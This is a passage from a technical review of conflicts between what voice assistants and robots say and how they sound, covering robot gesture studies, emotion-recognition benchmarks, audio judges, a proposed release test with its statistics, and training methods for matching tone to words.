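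The robot said the same sentences each time but made one of three gestures: a slight lowering of the head, an apologetic gesture or a display of intense joy. After each gesture, participants rated how sincere and how credible the robot seemed, choosing among "not at all", "rather not", "rather" and "totally".

Most participants found the robot sincere and credible when its gesture matched its words. When it apologised with the apologetic gesture, 97% found it rather or totally sincere and 83% found it rather or totally credible. When it congratulated itself with the joyful gesture, the figures were 80% and 72%.

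The results for non-matching gestures are less clear, especially for the apology with the joyful gesture, which is closest to a cheerful refusal. The sincerity ratings showed no reliable pattern. The credibility ratings were significantly concentrated at the two extremes, with 30% choosing "not at all" and 32% choosing "totally". Jost and colleagues suggest that people answered more or less at random because they didn't know what to make of the robot, but random answers should be spread evenly. It seems at least as likely that people had definite opinions and disagreed, with some following the words and others the gesture.

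When the robot congratulated itself with the apologetic gesture, about 77% of participants found it rather or totally lacking in credibility, though opinions on its sincerity were again divided. Jost and colleagues report the same credibility figure for the lowered head. People often lower their heads when they are sorry, but that gesture didn't suit the apology well either, and 43% found the robot not at all credible. A restrained gesture can apparently be too weak to support an apology.

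In a second experiment, 26 students watched a person and the robot hold four short conversations about a holiday, during which the robot occasionally made unsuitable gestures at random. Participants still gave the top rating for credibility in 60% of their answers, and nobody found the robot unpleasant. Jost and colleagues conclude that people forgive rare mistakes, which may be true in a chat about hiking. But the experiment had no comparison group that saw the robot without mistakes, so we can't tell whether the mistakes lowered the ratings.

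Both experiments tested gestures against words without varying the tone of voice. Jost and colleagues note that speech synthesisers of the time could not express emotion well. If the voice had sounded sorry, the joyful apology would probably have been either more convincing or more obviously absurd.

### Choosing a face from the dialogue

Newer systems let a language model choose the robot's expression during the conversation instead of scripting every reaction. *Xpress* (Antony, Stiber and Huang, 2025) does this for an animated face with 28 adjustable features. It works from text, so it takes no account of how the user sounds, and it controls only the face, not the tone of the robot's own voice.

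The storytelling version prepares everything in advance. It first produces the speech with a text-to-speech program, then transcribes the recording to find when the robot will say each word. A language model divides the story where the mood changes, and further language model calls describe a face for each part and write the code that animates it. Because the system plans the faces around finished audio, it can time a change of expression to a particular word. But this takes about seven minutes for a 500-word story, far too long for a conversation.

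The conversational version therefore chooses from a bank of prepared faces that cover 13 emotional states, including neutral, each at low or high intensity. While the user speaks, a small language model receives the transcript five words at a time and selects a reaction. When the user finishes, a larger model writes the reply and selects its emotion in the same step. The face shows this emotion for the first three seconds of the reply and then returns to neutral.

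This time limit prevents a smile from lasting through a long reply, but it can also end an expression too early. Each reply gets only one emotion, so if the robot says something friendly for four seconds and then refuses a request, a concerned face would appear during the friendly part and disappear before the refusal.

Fifteen people answered the robot's questions about their daily well-being. On average, they estimated that its face suited the conversation 75% of the time. Some noticed a delay, and others thought the intensity was wrong, including one who saw a lot of emotion in response to what they had eaten. Another thought the face changed too quickly, because it frowned when they mentioned a late night and then smiled when they mentioned feeling energetic. The study didn't compare the face with a neutral one or with another system, and participants didn't rate whether it matched the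 robot's voice.

That omission matters because a robot's face and voice can both be suitable less often than either is alone. Suppose the face is suitable 75% of the time and the voice 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be suitable in only 0.75 × 0.90, or about 68%, of cases. The real figure could be higher because a difficult sentence might mislead both, but in those cases the face and voice would be wrong together.

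Antony and colleagues acknowledge that expressions need to fit the tone and pace of speech, and suggest extending the system to other signals. A developer could start with the conversational version, in which the model that writes the reply also selects an emotion and an intensity, and send that selection to the voice as well.

Antony and colleagues contrast Xpress with a 2023 system by Mishra and others, which also used a language model to generate a robot's emotions in real time but with fixed categories. The conversational version of Xpress has fixed categories too, because turning detailed descriptions into faces took too long. Fixed categories can be too crude for a sensitive conversation. One participant said the robot would look sad about something depressing but not empathetic.

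### Lights and screens

Lights convey emotion less clearly than a body does. Janowski and André cite a study in which NAO's posture expressed the intended emotion more clearly than its eye colour or the sounds it played. Xpress also changes the colours of the face to suit the mood, but two of the 15 adults who watched its storytelling version had trouble connecting the changing shapes and colours with emotions. Some children made the connection more easily, and one explained that the face went black because the story had reached a very dark place.

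Users read a green light on a medical device as a status rather than a mood. If the device refuses a tablet while the light is green, the user may doubt whether it has refused. The robot experiments measured perceived emotion, sincerity and credibility, so they can't show how people resolve a contradiction about a fact. Nobody seems to have tested a status light or a tick on a screen against a tone of voice.

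### A human voice on a mechanical face

A robot's voice and body can also differ in how human they seem. Mitchell, Szerszen and colleagues (2011), in *A mismatch in the human realism of face and voice*, found that people judged a character to be eerie when its face and voice were mismatched in this way, such as a robot with a human voice. This mismatch of identity can occur even when both signals express the same emotion. It may also affect trust. In another experiment, people trusted a talking face less when one of the face and voice was human and the other artificial than when the two matched.

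The uncanny valley is the drop in people's liking for a robot or character that looks almost human. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* supports the idea that characters are unpleasant when they mix features that differ in realism, whether an artificial feature appears on a humanlike character or a humanlike feature appears on an artificial one.

A mechanical appearance doesn't prevent a robot from expressing emotion, however. Mishra and colleagues showed 305 people silent videos of a human actor and two Furhat characters, one humanlike and one mechanical-looking. Both characters used the same software for facial movements, set to the maximum to make the expressions easy to recognise. Among the 153 people who saw whole faces, recognition did not differ significantly between the three. The other 152 saw only the area around the eyes and recognised emotions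 less well in the mechanical character than in the other two.

The two kinds of mismatch need different repairs. If a robot smiles while it apologises, changing the expression or its timing should help, and a more humanlike face is unnecessary. If a mechanical-looking robot sounds unsettlingly human, a better-timed smile won't help, but a different voice might. Replacing a robot's flat synthetic voice with a native audio model could fix an emotional conflict but create a mismatch of identity. If users then rated the robot lower, developers would have to vary the tone while keeping the speaker's identity constant to find out whether tone or identity was responsible.

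## Detecting conflicts before release

A developer can't find a cheerful refusal by reading transcripts, because nothing is wrong with the words. Somebody has to listen, which is slow. Ten thousand test replies of six seconds each take almost 17 hours to play once, or about 150 hours if nine people hear every reply. Software can do part of this work, but many of the models that could do it rely too heavily on the words, as do the models they would be checking.

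### Comparing the words with the voice

The simplest detector estimates the emotion of a reply from its text, estimates it again from the audio, and compares the two. The audio estimate has to come from a program that doesn't use the transcript. Otherwise the words would pull it towards the text estimate and hide the difference.

If both estimates use valence and arousal scales that run from −1 to 1, the difference is the straight-line distance between two points:

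distance = √((voice valence − text valence)² + (voice arousal − text arousal)²)

Suppose the text of the bedside dispenser's refusal has a valence of −0.6 and an arousal of −0.2, since it is bad news without agitation. A bright voice with a valence of 0.7 and an arousal of 0.5 differs from the text by 1.3 in valence and 0.7 in arousal, so the distance is √(1.69 + 0.49), or about 1.48. For a calm voice with a valence of 0 and an arousal of −0.4, the distance is √(0.36 + 0.04), or about 0.63. A threshold of 1 would flag the bright voice and pass the calm one.

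The table adds two other ways of speaking the same refusal. All the positions are illustrative.

| Voice | Valence | Arousal | Distance from the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.48 |
| Warm and consoling | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.91 |
| Angry | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| Calm | 0 | −0.4 | 0.63 |

The warm voice may well be the best of the four for someone in pain, yet it is further from the words than the calm voice and about as far as the angry one. The distance doesn't show the direction of the difference. Using it also assumes that the voice should express the same emotion as the words, but a good nurse gives bad news in a kind voice.

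A developer could instead define a region of acceptable voices for each kind of reply. For a gentle refusal, the region might run from −0.5 to 0.4 in valence and from −0.5 to 0.1 in arousal, which includes the calm and warm voices and excludes the bright and angry ones. An emergency would need a region with higher arousal, so this method could also catch some conflicts between voice and situation. Measuring the voice's distance from the words can't do that reliably, because a soothing murmur may match soothing words while the user is in danger. But people would have to set the regions by listening to examples.

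Both methods depend on accurate estimates. If the audio estimate can be wrong by up to 0.3 on each scale, the calm voice's distance could be as high as 1.03 and the bright voice's as low as 1.08, which leaves a gap of only 0.05 for a threshold. If the error can reach 0.4, the two ranges overlap.

### A score tested against listeners

Jing and Laban turn the distance into a continuous incongruence score. For the text, they look up each word in a lexicon of human ratings and average the values. For the audio, they use a speech model that estimates emotion from the sound. They also add a third scale, dominance, for how much in control the speaker seems.

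To avoid choosing a threshold by hand, they fit two overlapping bell curves to the distances in a collection of recordings, one centred on smaller distances and one on larger. The score is the probability that a recording belongs to the large-distance group:

score = height of the large-distance curve ÷ combined height of both curves

Each height is measured at the recording's own distance and weighted by the size of its group. A score near 0 means words and voice agree, and a score near 1 means they conflict.

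Two raters per collection then judged whether the words and voice matched in 180 acted recordings, 120 lines from the television series *Friends* and 120 clips of people giving opinions in online videos. The rank correlation between the score and their judgments was 0.65 for the acted recordings, 0.58 for the *Friends* lines and 0.62 for the opinion clips. Among the acted recordings, the raters found a conflict in 15 to 17% of those with low scores and 85 to 92% of those with middle or high scores. The score therefore separated matches from conflicts fairly well, but a high score was hardly a stronger sign of conflict than a middle one.

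The two raters agreed with each other only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 to 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more with the score, at 0.63 to 0.73, in all three collections. Two people are too few to establish what listeners in general would call a conflict.

Jing and Laban built the score for speech that people address to models, and used it to predict when a model would misjudge the speaker's emotion. A developer applying it to a model's own replies would have to solve several problems. Averaging the words doesn't account for how they combine, so "you can have another one now" and "you can't have another one now" would get similar text estimates. Very short utterances may get no estimate at all, a problem that excluded about a fifth of the *Friends* lines.

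The curves would also need a fixed reference. If a developer fitted them to replies from a system that never sounded wrong, the method would still sort those replies into two groups. The developer could avoid this by fitting the curves once, to recordings that people have already judged.

The scores also depend heavily on the choice of software. When Jing and Laban replaced the audio model, the new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.39 to 0.58. When they replaced both the audio model and the lexicon, the correlation fell to between 0.05 and 0.20. Two detectors that follow the same principle could therefore flag largely different replies.

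### Cheerful voices that software labels neutral

*VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current systems recognise emotion from sound. Speakers recorded each script in three assigned emotions, so the words alone gave little indication of the emotion. The test has 280 clips, 40 for each of seven emotions, so random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of the six systems tested, was right on 44.3% of clips, and GPT-Realtime-2 was right on 27.9%.

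For a release test, the kind of error matters more than the total number of errors. Across the six systems, 45% of all answers were "neutral", although only one clip in seven was. Of the 240 answers for happy voices, 98 were "happy" and 85 were "neutral". A detector with the same bias would label many cheerful refusals as neutral. GPT-Realtime-2 recognised only a quarter of the happy clips. A specialised service from Hume AI recognised 62.5% of them, the best result for that emotion, but none of the fearful clips.

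When the systems answered "fearful", they were right 78% of the time, but they recognised only 15% of the fearful clips. A report of fear therefore deserves attention, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the speaker doesn't sound afraid. These figures come from acted speech in one American accent, and a single reviewer confirmed each label, so they may not apply to subtler synthetic voices.

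Models identify emotion much more accurately when they compare two recordings than when they label one. In tests by Ayllon and colleagues, no model named the emotion in a clip correctly more than 22.7% of the time, though the models had to choose among 48 overlapping labels. Asked which of two clips expressed a given emotion more strongly, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

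A developer could use this by recording a suitable version of each refusal and asking which sounds happier, the recording or the system's reply. The answer wouldn't show how much happier, and a reply slightly happier than the recording may be acceptable. Some weaker models did no better than chance when the two clips were in one file with a beep between them, so the developer would also need to test how the clips are presented.

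### Audio judges that infer tone from words

A developer can ask an audio judge, a model that listens to a reply and scores it, whether the tone suits the words, instead of making separate estimates. The judge may miss a conflict, though, because many audio models exhibit text dominance, which means they follow the words over the tone. Such a judge will report regret when it receives "I'm sorry, I can't do that" in a delighted voice.

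These errors are systematic, because such a judge is more likely to approve the voice when the apology is better written, whatever the voice sounds like. The judge will also look accurate on ordinary replies, where the tone usually matches the words, but fail on the rare replies that the test should find.

In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-audio. They found that the model often constructed a plausible context from the words, then ignored the actual tone or invented one, even with pairs of recordings that had the same words and different tones.

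Ayllon and colleagues compared the scores of seven audio judges with human ratings of synthetic speech. Agreement was highest on questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a voice read a number correctly or pronounced a word properly in context. It was lower on sound quality and on how well a voice played a role, and especially low on whether a voice still sounded like the same speaker under strain.

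The judges' ratings of expressiveness had an average correlation of 0.47 with human ratings. Excluding tests in which the words revealed the emotion or an instruction specified it, the correlation was 0.25. A judge with a respectable overall score for expressiveness may therefore be of little use for assessing the tone of a plainly worded refusal. Ayllon and colleagues compared judges and people only on text-to-speech, so the figures for live conversation could differ.

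A developer can easily check whether a judge has this weakness. If the judge gives a refusal the same score in a bright voice as in a gentle one, it isn't measuring tone. If it gives the same scores from the transcript alone as from the audio, it is probably grading the words.

### Analysing words and tone separately

Yang and colleagues built a judge that keeps the words and the tone separate until the last step. One program transcribes the user's speech and the reply. Others analyse the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender, and another model is instructed to describe the tone of the reply and ignore its words. A text model then receives these results as text and scores how well the reply suits the user, from 1 to 5.

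The programs that analyse the user's voice learned from recordings of the same sentences spoken in different styles. When "I just bumped into my ex" appears in both a sad and a surprised voice, the words are the same for both labels, so the program has to use the sound to choose between them. Yang and colleagues call this PolyTone training.

They compared the judge with three human experts on 200 user prompts in each of four categories. The table shows the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores.

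| Judge | Average of four categories | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis, with true labels for the user's voice | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.779 |
| The same, without any information about the reply's tone | 0.757 | 0.742 | 0.731 |
| Separate analysis, with predicted labels for the user's voice | 0.723 | 0.684 | 0.703 |
| The same, without identical-sentence training | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.669 |
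| gpt-audio, judging the recordings directly | 0.618 | 0.612 | 0.541 |

The fairest comparison is between 0.723 and 0.618, because neither judge was given the user's true emotion from the dataset. Separate analysis helps, and training on identical sentences accounts for some of the gain, mainly for emotion and sarcasm.

In the row without the reply's tone, the judge still reached 0.757, and adding a description of the tone raised this by only 0.019. Most of the judge's agreement with people therefore came from whether the reply's words suited the user, as when a model congratulates someone who is angry. That is worth measuring, but it doesn't show that the judge would detect a well-worded refusal spoken in the wrong tone.

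Yang and colleagues have some more direct evidence about tone. Four speech synthesisers read the same replies, and the judge ranked them in the same order as the experts did. But the judge's average scores were closer together, ranging from 4.46 to 4.65 compared with the experts' 3.97 to 4.47. Some of what the experts heard may also have been sound quality rather than tone.

The judge also scored real conversational systems too high. In the emotion category, experts gave three speech-to-speech models between 2.4 and 2.7, while the judge gave them between 3.5 and 3.7. A developer who required a score of 3 would have approved all three models using the judge's scores, even though the experts scored them all below that threshold. Even if a judge ranks systems correctly, developers need to calibrate its scores against human ratings before using them to decide which models pass. The same caution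 applies to using the judge as a training reward, and Yang and colleagues also built a faster version for that purpose.

### Descriptions instead of labels

The correlation was 0.757 when the text model had no information about tone. Giving the model an emotion label for the reply lowered the correlation to 0.731, while a written description such as "reassuring" or "apologetic" raised it. Yang and colleagues suggest that labels such as "sad" and "angry" describe what a speaker feels, whereas an assistant's tone mostly expresses an attitude towards the listener.

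*STEB* (Cheng, Bian and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether translated speech keeps the emotion of the original, also compares descriptions rather than labels. One model describes the audio in detail, another condenses the description, and a text model compares the result with a description of the source. The comparison is run three times to reduce random variation. Cheng and colleagues argue that matching labels would miss differences in intensity, since mild regret and open weeping can both be labelled sad.

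Their method scores laughs, sighs and other nonverbal sounds separately, by type, number, order and position. This would be useful for refusals, because a short laugh after "I can't give you another one" might barely change the clip's average valence but would change how the whole reply comes across. A developer could adapt the method by replacing the description of the source with a description of the tone the situation calls for.

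However, a model that describes audio also receives the words, so it may call a voice apologetic only because the speaker apologises. The best check is still to play it the same sentences in different tones.

### Replies that people read and replies that people hear

People who review replies on a screen can make a similar mistake. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) used 100 prompts with two replies each. Some participants read the replies and others heard them in a neutral synthetic voice. About nine people rated each reply in each form, on a scale from 1 to 100.

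The readers and the listeners preferred the same reply for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is not reliably better than chance. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since even two groups of listeners would differ on close pairs, and agreement rose when the preferences were stronger. Listeners also rated replies about six points higher overall, but adding six points to the readers' scores doesn't predict the listeners' preferences. Hearing the replies moved preferences in different directions on different prompts, with no consistent overall shift. The preferred reply changed for 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the previous turn, compared with 35% of the others. Refusals and corrections also usually depend on what came before.

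The listeners also made finer distinctions. When they preferred one reply, their ratings of the two differed by an average of 28 points, compared with 42 for readers. A pass mark based on written replies could therefore be wrong for spoken ones.

Broukhim and colleagues excluded refusals, and their main experiment used a single voice. The experiment therefore shows that hearing a reply changes people's judgment, but not how a bad tone affects that judgment. In a smaller follow-up, the listeners' judgments were closer to the readers' when the voice was more expressive.

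The study also gives some guidance on how many raters a test needs. The reliability of one listener's rating was 0.31, where 1 would mean that differences between ratings reflected only differences between replies. For the average of *k* listeners with a single-listener reliability of *r*, a standard formula gives:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Three listeners would reach about 0.58 and nine about 0.80. Experts who answer a narrow question about tone may agree more than these participants did about overall quality, but a developer should measure the experts' agreement before using only three.

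### What is known about current systems

Google and OpenAI advertise how well Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and GPT-Realtime-2 respond to upset users, but outsiders can't check these claims without knowing how often the models' tone is unsuitable.

In an outside evaluation, Ayllon and colleagues had people rate both systems in calls with poor sound, an urgent problem or a hostile user. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live received 3.89 and GPT-Realtime-2 received 3.80 on a combined score for staying useful under these conditions. That score covers whether the system completed the task, calmed an urgent caller and left a hostile one satisfied, so it doesn't isolate tone. Gemini's voice also scored 4.19 for naturalness, while GPT-Realtime-2 was not among the top five, but a natural voice can still be unsuitable. None of the scenarios centres on a refusal.

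A more informative entry in a system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and risks, would give the number of refusals and bad-news replies tested and name the voices and standing instructions used. It would also describe the listeners and state how many replies they found unsuitable.

### A proposed release test

No standard test for these conflicts exists, but the evidence so far suggests what one could contain. It would concentrate on the situations where a default cheerful voice does most harm:

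| Situation | What stays the same | What changes | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The request and the rule that forbids it | The user's tone and the system's voice | The system sounds pleased to refuse |
| Bad news | The form of the message | Its seriousness, from a late parcel to a cancelled operation | The system sounds equally bright about both |
| Correction | The earlier wrong answer | The harm it could have caused | The system breezily corrects a dangerous dose |
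| Escalating call | The opening of the conversation | The point at which the user mentions danger | The system stays leisurely afterwards |

Testers should run the system as customers will use it, with the same voice, standing instructions and connection to other software. Testing in a neutral laboratory setting would not reveal that an instruction to "sound upbeat" also affects refusals.

The developer should record the same refusals and warnings in bright, flat, gentle and urgent voices, and have listeners confirm how each recording sounds. Mixing these recordings with real replies shows how many known conflicts the detector and the raters catch, and how often they object to a suitable voice. To test the system itself, the developer should record users' requests with identical words in calm and distressed voices, and check whether its tone changes in response.

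Tests should deliver the same bad news at the start of some conversations and late in others, because models can lose a sad or serious tone within a few turns. Some conversations should include a cheerful exchange just before the refusal, and some should include a pause in which the system says "let me check that".

For a robot or a device with a screen, the test needs video with synchronised sound. One group of raters can judge the sound alone, another the silent picture and a third both together. If the voice and the picture each seem suitable but the combination doesn't, the problem may be timing. The video also shows how long a smile or a green light lasts after a refusal begins.

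Raters should be blind to which system they are hearing and what tone the developer intended. They need the preceding conversation, since a reply can sound fine by itself but wrong in context. People find it hard to judge directly whether words and tone conflict, so simple questions are best, such as "How does the speaker seem to feel about telling you this?" and "Does the voice suit the situation?" A separate question can check whether raters understood the decision.

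Participants in a study by Broukhim and colleagues favoured whichever reply they heard second, so the order of replies should vary between raters. Raters should also resemble the intended users in language and age, since older listeners rely less on tone.

Software can help direct raters' time by identifying close cases, which need more listeners. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, a single human rating matched the full panel's choice for 76 to 78% of the prompts whose replies differed most according to an AI judge, but for only 49 to 52% of those whose replies differed least. That finding concerns general preference, so the developer would have to confirm it for tone.

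### False alarms and rare failures

Detector accuracy can be misleading when conflicts are rare. Suppose that 2% of replies have a real conflict and that the detector flags 80% of these (its sensitivity), along with 10% of the replies that are fine. In 10,000 replies, the results would be:

- **Replies with a conflict:** 200, of which the detector flags 160 and misses 40.
- **Replies without a conflict:** 9,800, of which the detector wrongly flags 980.

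The detector raises 1,140 flags, of which only 160 (14%) are correct. On a test set in which half the replies had a conflict, 89% of the same detector's flags would be correct, so a result from a balanced set is a poor guide to performance in use. For half the flags to be correct when 2% of replies have a conflict, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to about 1.6%.

A detector like this can still save work, because people would have to listen to 1,140 replies instead of 10,000. They should also check a random sample of the replies that passed, because about one in 220 of those would contain a missed conflict.

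The share of flagged replies is not an estimate of the conflict rate. Here it is 11.4%, almost six times the true figure. If the developer knows the detector's error rates, a correction is possible:

conflict rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

This gives (0.114 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 2%. But the result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the developer assumed a rate of 9% instead of 10%, the estimate would be 3.4%, and at 11% it would be 0.6%. When conflicts are rare, having people rate a random sample gives a more trustworthy estimate than correcting the count of flags.

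A model that passes every trial may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%. Passing all 300 trials therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. A service that delivers a million refusals a month could still get the tone wrong in up to about 10,000 of them. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

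The bound assumes that the raters notice every failure. If they miss one in five, it rises to about 1.25%. The bound also applies only to the full mixture of cases. If the 300 trials are split evenly among the four situations, with 75 each, the bound for refusals alone is about 4%.

The trials must be independent too, and 300 runs of a few scripts are not. Suppose the developer runs 30 scripts ten times each, and outcomes for the same script have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 runs then provide about as much information as 55 independent trials, and the upper bound is roughly 5%. Adding scripts, voices and users would improve the test far more than repeating the same scripts. A new voice, a revised standing instruction or an update to the model can change the failure rate, so the developer needs to test again after each of these changes.

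## Training and controlling models to match tone to words

If a release test shows that a model refuses requests in a cheerful tone, the developer can tell the model which tone to use or train it to choose a suitable one. Instructions are simpler, but someone must know the right tone in advance. Training removes that requirement but needs a reward that reflects tone, and most audio judges are poor at providing one.

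### Style instructions and emotion labels

Explicit control sets the tone before the model produces any speech. EMOVA-7B does this with emotion labels. Other models take the style from the user, who might ask for an answer "in a sad voice".

Developers produce most spoken training data by running text-to-speech over written dialogues, so it gives models little practice at matching tone to words. *UltraVoice* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a dataset of 100,770 spoken exchanges, about 830 hours of audio. In 84,832 of them, the request specifies an emotion, speed, volume, accent or language, or a combination of styles.

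Tu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on this data and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the audio of their replies. The share judged to be in the requested style rose by 15 to 40 percentage points. The smallest model improved most, from 28.3% to 68.4%. Fifteen people also rated a sample of that model's replies, and heard the requested emotion in 23% of them before training and 82% after. Gemini's figures for the same sample were lower, at 17% and 63%.

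This training teaches a model to sound sad on request, but not to judge when a sad tone is appropriate. A 7B model trained on UltraVoice had the lowest score in the earlier EmoAlign comparison, where models had to choose their own tone. The comparison doesn't include the same model before UltraVoice training, so it can't show whether the training raised or lowered its score.

A single label also fails when the content of a reply changes halfway. Suppose the bedside dispenser says, "The night nurse is on her way. I can't give you another tablet until six." A happy label makes the refusal sound cheerful, while a sad one makes the nurse's arrival sound like bad news. Labelling each sentence separately would solve this example, but not "She's coming, but not before six", which changes mid-sentence. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed labels can't follow an intention that changes during a dialogue,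 but they didn't test replies of this kind.

In *Sympatheia*, Dindar, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the label with two numbers in the model's system prompt, one for valence and one for arousal, each between −1 and 1. These describe the user's emotion, so the model still has to work out how to answer someone in that state. The numbers can come from a camera, from heart or skin sensors, or from the user's own description.

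The training data contains about 18,000 synthetic exchanges. In 12,000 of them, the user's speech expresses an emotion. The other 6,000 pair each of 500 neutral questions with 12 replies, one per emotion, so only the two numbers show which reply is suitable. Dindar and colleagues left the numbers out of a third of the non-neutral examples so that the model would still work without them.

People gave Sympatheia an average rating of 3.86 for emotional appropriateness, compared with 3.32 for Qwen3-Omni and 2.23 for GLM-4-Voice, the model Sympatheia is based on. Sympatheia's pitch also tended to be higher when the target arousal was higher. The rank correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.12 for GLM-4-Voice.

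Software that reads emotion from a face or a sensor is often unsure, so Dindar and colleagues average the possibilities:

position sent to the model = sum of (probability of each emotion × that emotion's position)

This works when the candidates are similar, such as sad and tired. But if the software assigns equal probabilities to "excited" and "anxious", their valences largely cancel out, and the model receives a description of someone activated but neither happy nor unhappy. The position also applies to the whole reply, so Sympatheia doesn't handle content that changes halfway through.

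### How SASLM derives a tone from its own plan

SASLM needs no label. Because hidden states are a poor guide to prosody by themselves, it extracts from them only what helps the voice.

For each piece of text, a small network reads the hidden state and computes an "expressive intent", which is another list of numbers. The intent then adjusts the embedding that represents the text:

adjusted embedding = (1 + scale) × normalised embedding + shift

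The model calculates the scale and shift from the intent. Both start at zero, so the intent initially has no effect on what the speech-producing part receives. As training continues, the intent increasingly affects how that part says the words.

With no limit on its content, the intent could simply copy the hidden state, including information about the words that interferes with pronunciation. Wang and colleagues prevent this with an information bottleneck. In simple form, the training minimises:

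loss = error in predicting the speech + *β* × information in the intent

The first term rewards an intent that helps reproduce expressive recordings. The second penalizes all information in the intent, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The words already reach the speech-producing part through the embeddings, so repeating them in the intent increases the penalty without improving the speech much.

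Wang and colleagues penalise all the information that the intent shares with the hidden state. Ideally, they would penalise only the information it shares with the words, but that is too hard to compute. The first amount is always at least as large as the second, because the model computes the intent from the hidden state alone.

The penalty also favours gradual changes. It is lowest when each intent is close to 0.95 times the previous one, so the expected influence of a mood falls by half over about 14 pieces of text. A sudden change is still possible if it improves the speech enough to outweigh the penalty. Favouring gradual changes suits a reply with a steady mood, but it might blur the change in "She's coming, but not before six".

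The first stage of training uses about 2,000 hours of spoken answers to train the new layers and the speech-producing part. The second uses about 800 hours of expressive speech and also adjusts the last layer of the language model. In the third, the model learns from its own ratings:

1. The model writes one reply to a user's request and speaks it 32 times.
2. A text-to-speech program reads the same reply without the conversation, which provides a reference.
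3. The model writes criteria for emotion, prosody and naturalness, then scores every version 0, 0.5 or 1 on each.
4. Training makes the best versions that beat the reference more likely, and the worst versions that fall below it less likely.

The total score is:

reward = emotion + prosody + naturalness, or 0 if more than 20% of the words come out wrong

All 32 versions have the same words, so the model can improve its score only by changing the voice. This makes the stage well suited to correcting the cheerful refusal. Unlike EmoAlign, the emotion criterion also distinguishes a weak emotion from a contradictory one. It gives 0.5 to rage that sounds like mild annoyance and 0 to a sad message in a cheerful voice.

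The table shows what each part contributed.

| Version of SASLM | Audio judge's overall rating (1–5) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 4.17 | 3.61% |
| Hidden states adjust the embeddings, without a bottleneck | 4.22 | 6.50% |
| The same, with the bottleneck | 4.31 | 4.74% |
| With the bottleneck and self-reward | 4.33 | 4.56% |
| With the bottleneck and rewards from a 30B model | 4.38 | 4.21% |

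The architecture accounts for 0.14 points of the improvement and self-reward for only 0.02. The last stage added 0.07 when a larger model supplied the rewards, so SASLM's listening ability may limit the gain from self-reward. On MMAU, a test of general audio understanding, SASLM scored 39.6%, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 71.5%.

All these ratings come from one audio judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wang and colleagues report no margin of error, so a difference of 0.02 could be noise. The judge's prompt also has it infer the right emotion from the dialogue and the reply's text before it processes the audio. A judge prone to text dominance could then attribute the emotion it had just predicted to the voice. The comparison doesn't include EmoAlign scores for each version, so it doesn't show how much each part reduced voice-word conflicts.

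### ParaS2SAlign: learning from an outside judge

Yang and colleagues based a training method, ParaS2SAlign, on the judge described in the previous section. They started with Kimi-Audio, which tended to give similar replies whatever the user's tone. Rewarding good replies would have had little effect at first, because the model produced so few of them.

Training began with supervised learning on demonstrations. A text model wrote a suitable reply and tone for each spoken request, a text-to-speech program produced ten versions, and people picked the expressive ones. The full set contains 100 hours of requests and replies.

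The full judge is too slow for the next kind of training, so Yang and colleagues trained a single, faster model to predict its scores directly from the recordings. To get the training data, they had the partly trained model answer up to 10,000 requests 32 times each, and the full judge scored every reply.

The last step was reinforcement learning with a method called group-relative policy optimisation. The model answers each request eight times, and the fast judge scores the answers. Each reply's advantage depends on how it compares with the others:

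advantage = (reply's score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four replies score 4 and four score 2, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. The better replies then have an advantage of 1 and the worse ones −1, and training makes the better ones more likely. The model learns nothing when all the scores are equal, as they often were when Yang and colleagues tried groups of two.

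The table shows average scores out of 5 on their benchmark, ParaS2SBench. The human ratings come from ten people who hadn't seen the scoring guideline and who heard a smaller sample of 30 requests per category.

| System | Automatic judge | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 2.350 | 2.699 |
| Cascade that ignores the user's tone | 3.176 | 3.230 |
| Kimi-Audio after supervised training | 3.955 | 3.996 |
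| Kimi-Audio after reinforcement learning | 4.382 | 4.303 |
| Topline: a system given the true labels for the user's voice | 4.725 | 4.922 |

A system can average about 3 on the synthetic half of the benchmark's prompts without using tone, because those prompts come in pairs. Each pair has the same sentence, such as "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house", spoken once in a happy voice and once in an angry one. A system that congratulates both speakers might score 5 for the happy voice and 1 for the angry one, which averages 3. The cascade scored 3.022 on these pairs. It scored higher on real recordings, at 3.487, probably because they are unpaired and their words can reveal the emotion.

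Kimi-Audio's improvement from 2.350 to 4.382 therefore overstates how much it learned about tone. It started below the cascade, which ignores tone, so some of the gain must come from fixing other problems. Its final lead over the cascade, about 1.2 points, is a better measure of what it learned about tone.

The scores don't show how much of that gain comes from the voice. The scoring guideline gives 4 points to a reply whose words suit the user but whose tone adds nothing, so the model could have reached 3.955 through better wording alone. An average of 4.382 requires some 5s, which are meant for replies whose tone also helps. But as the previous section explained, the judge's agreement with people comes mostly from the words of the reply.

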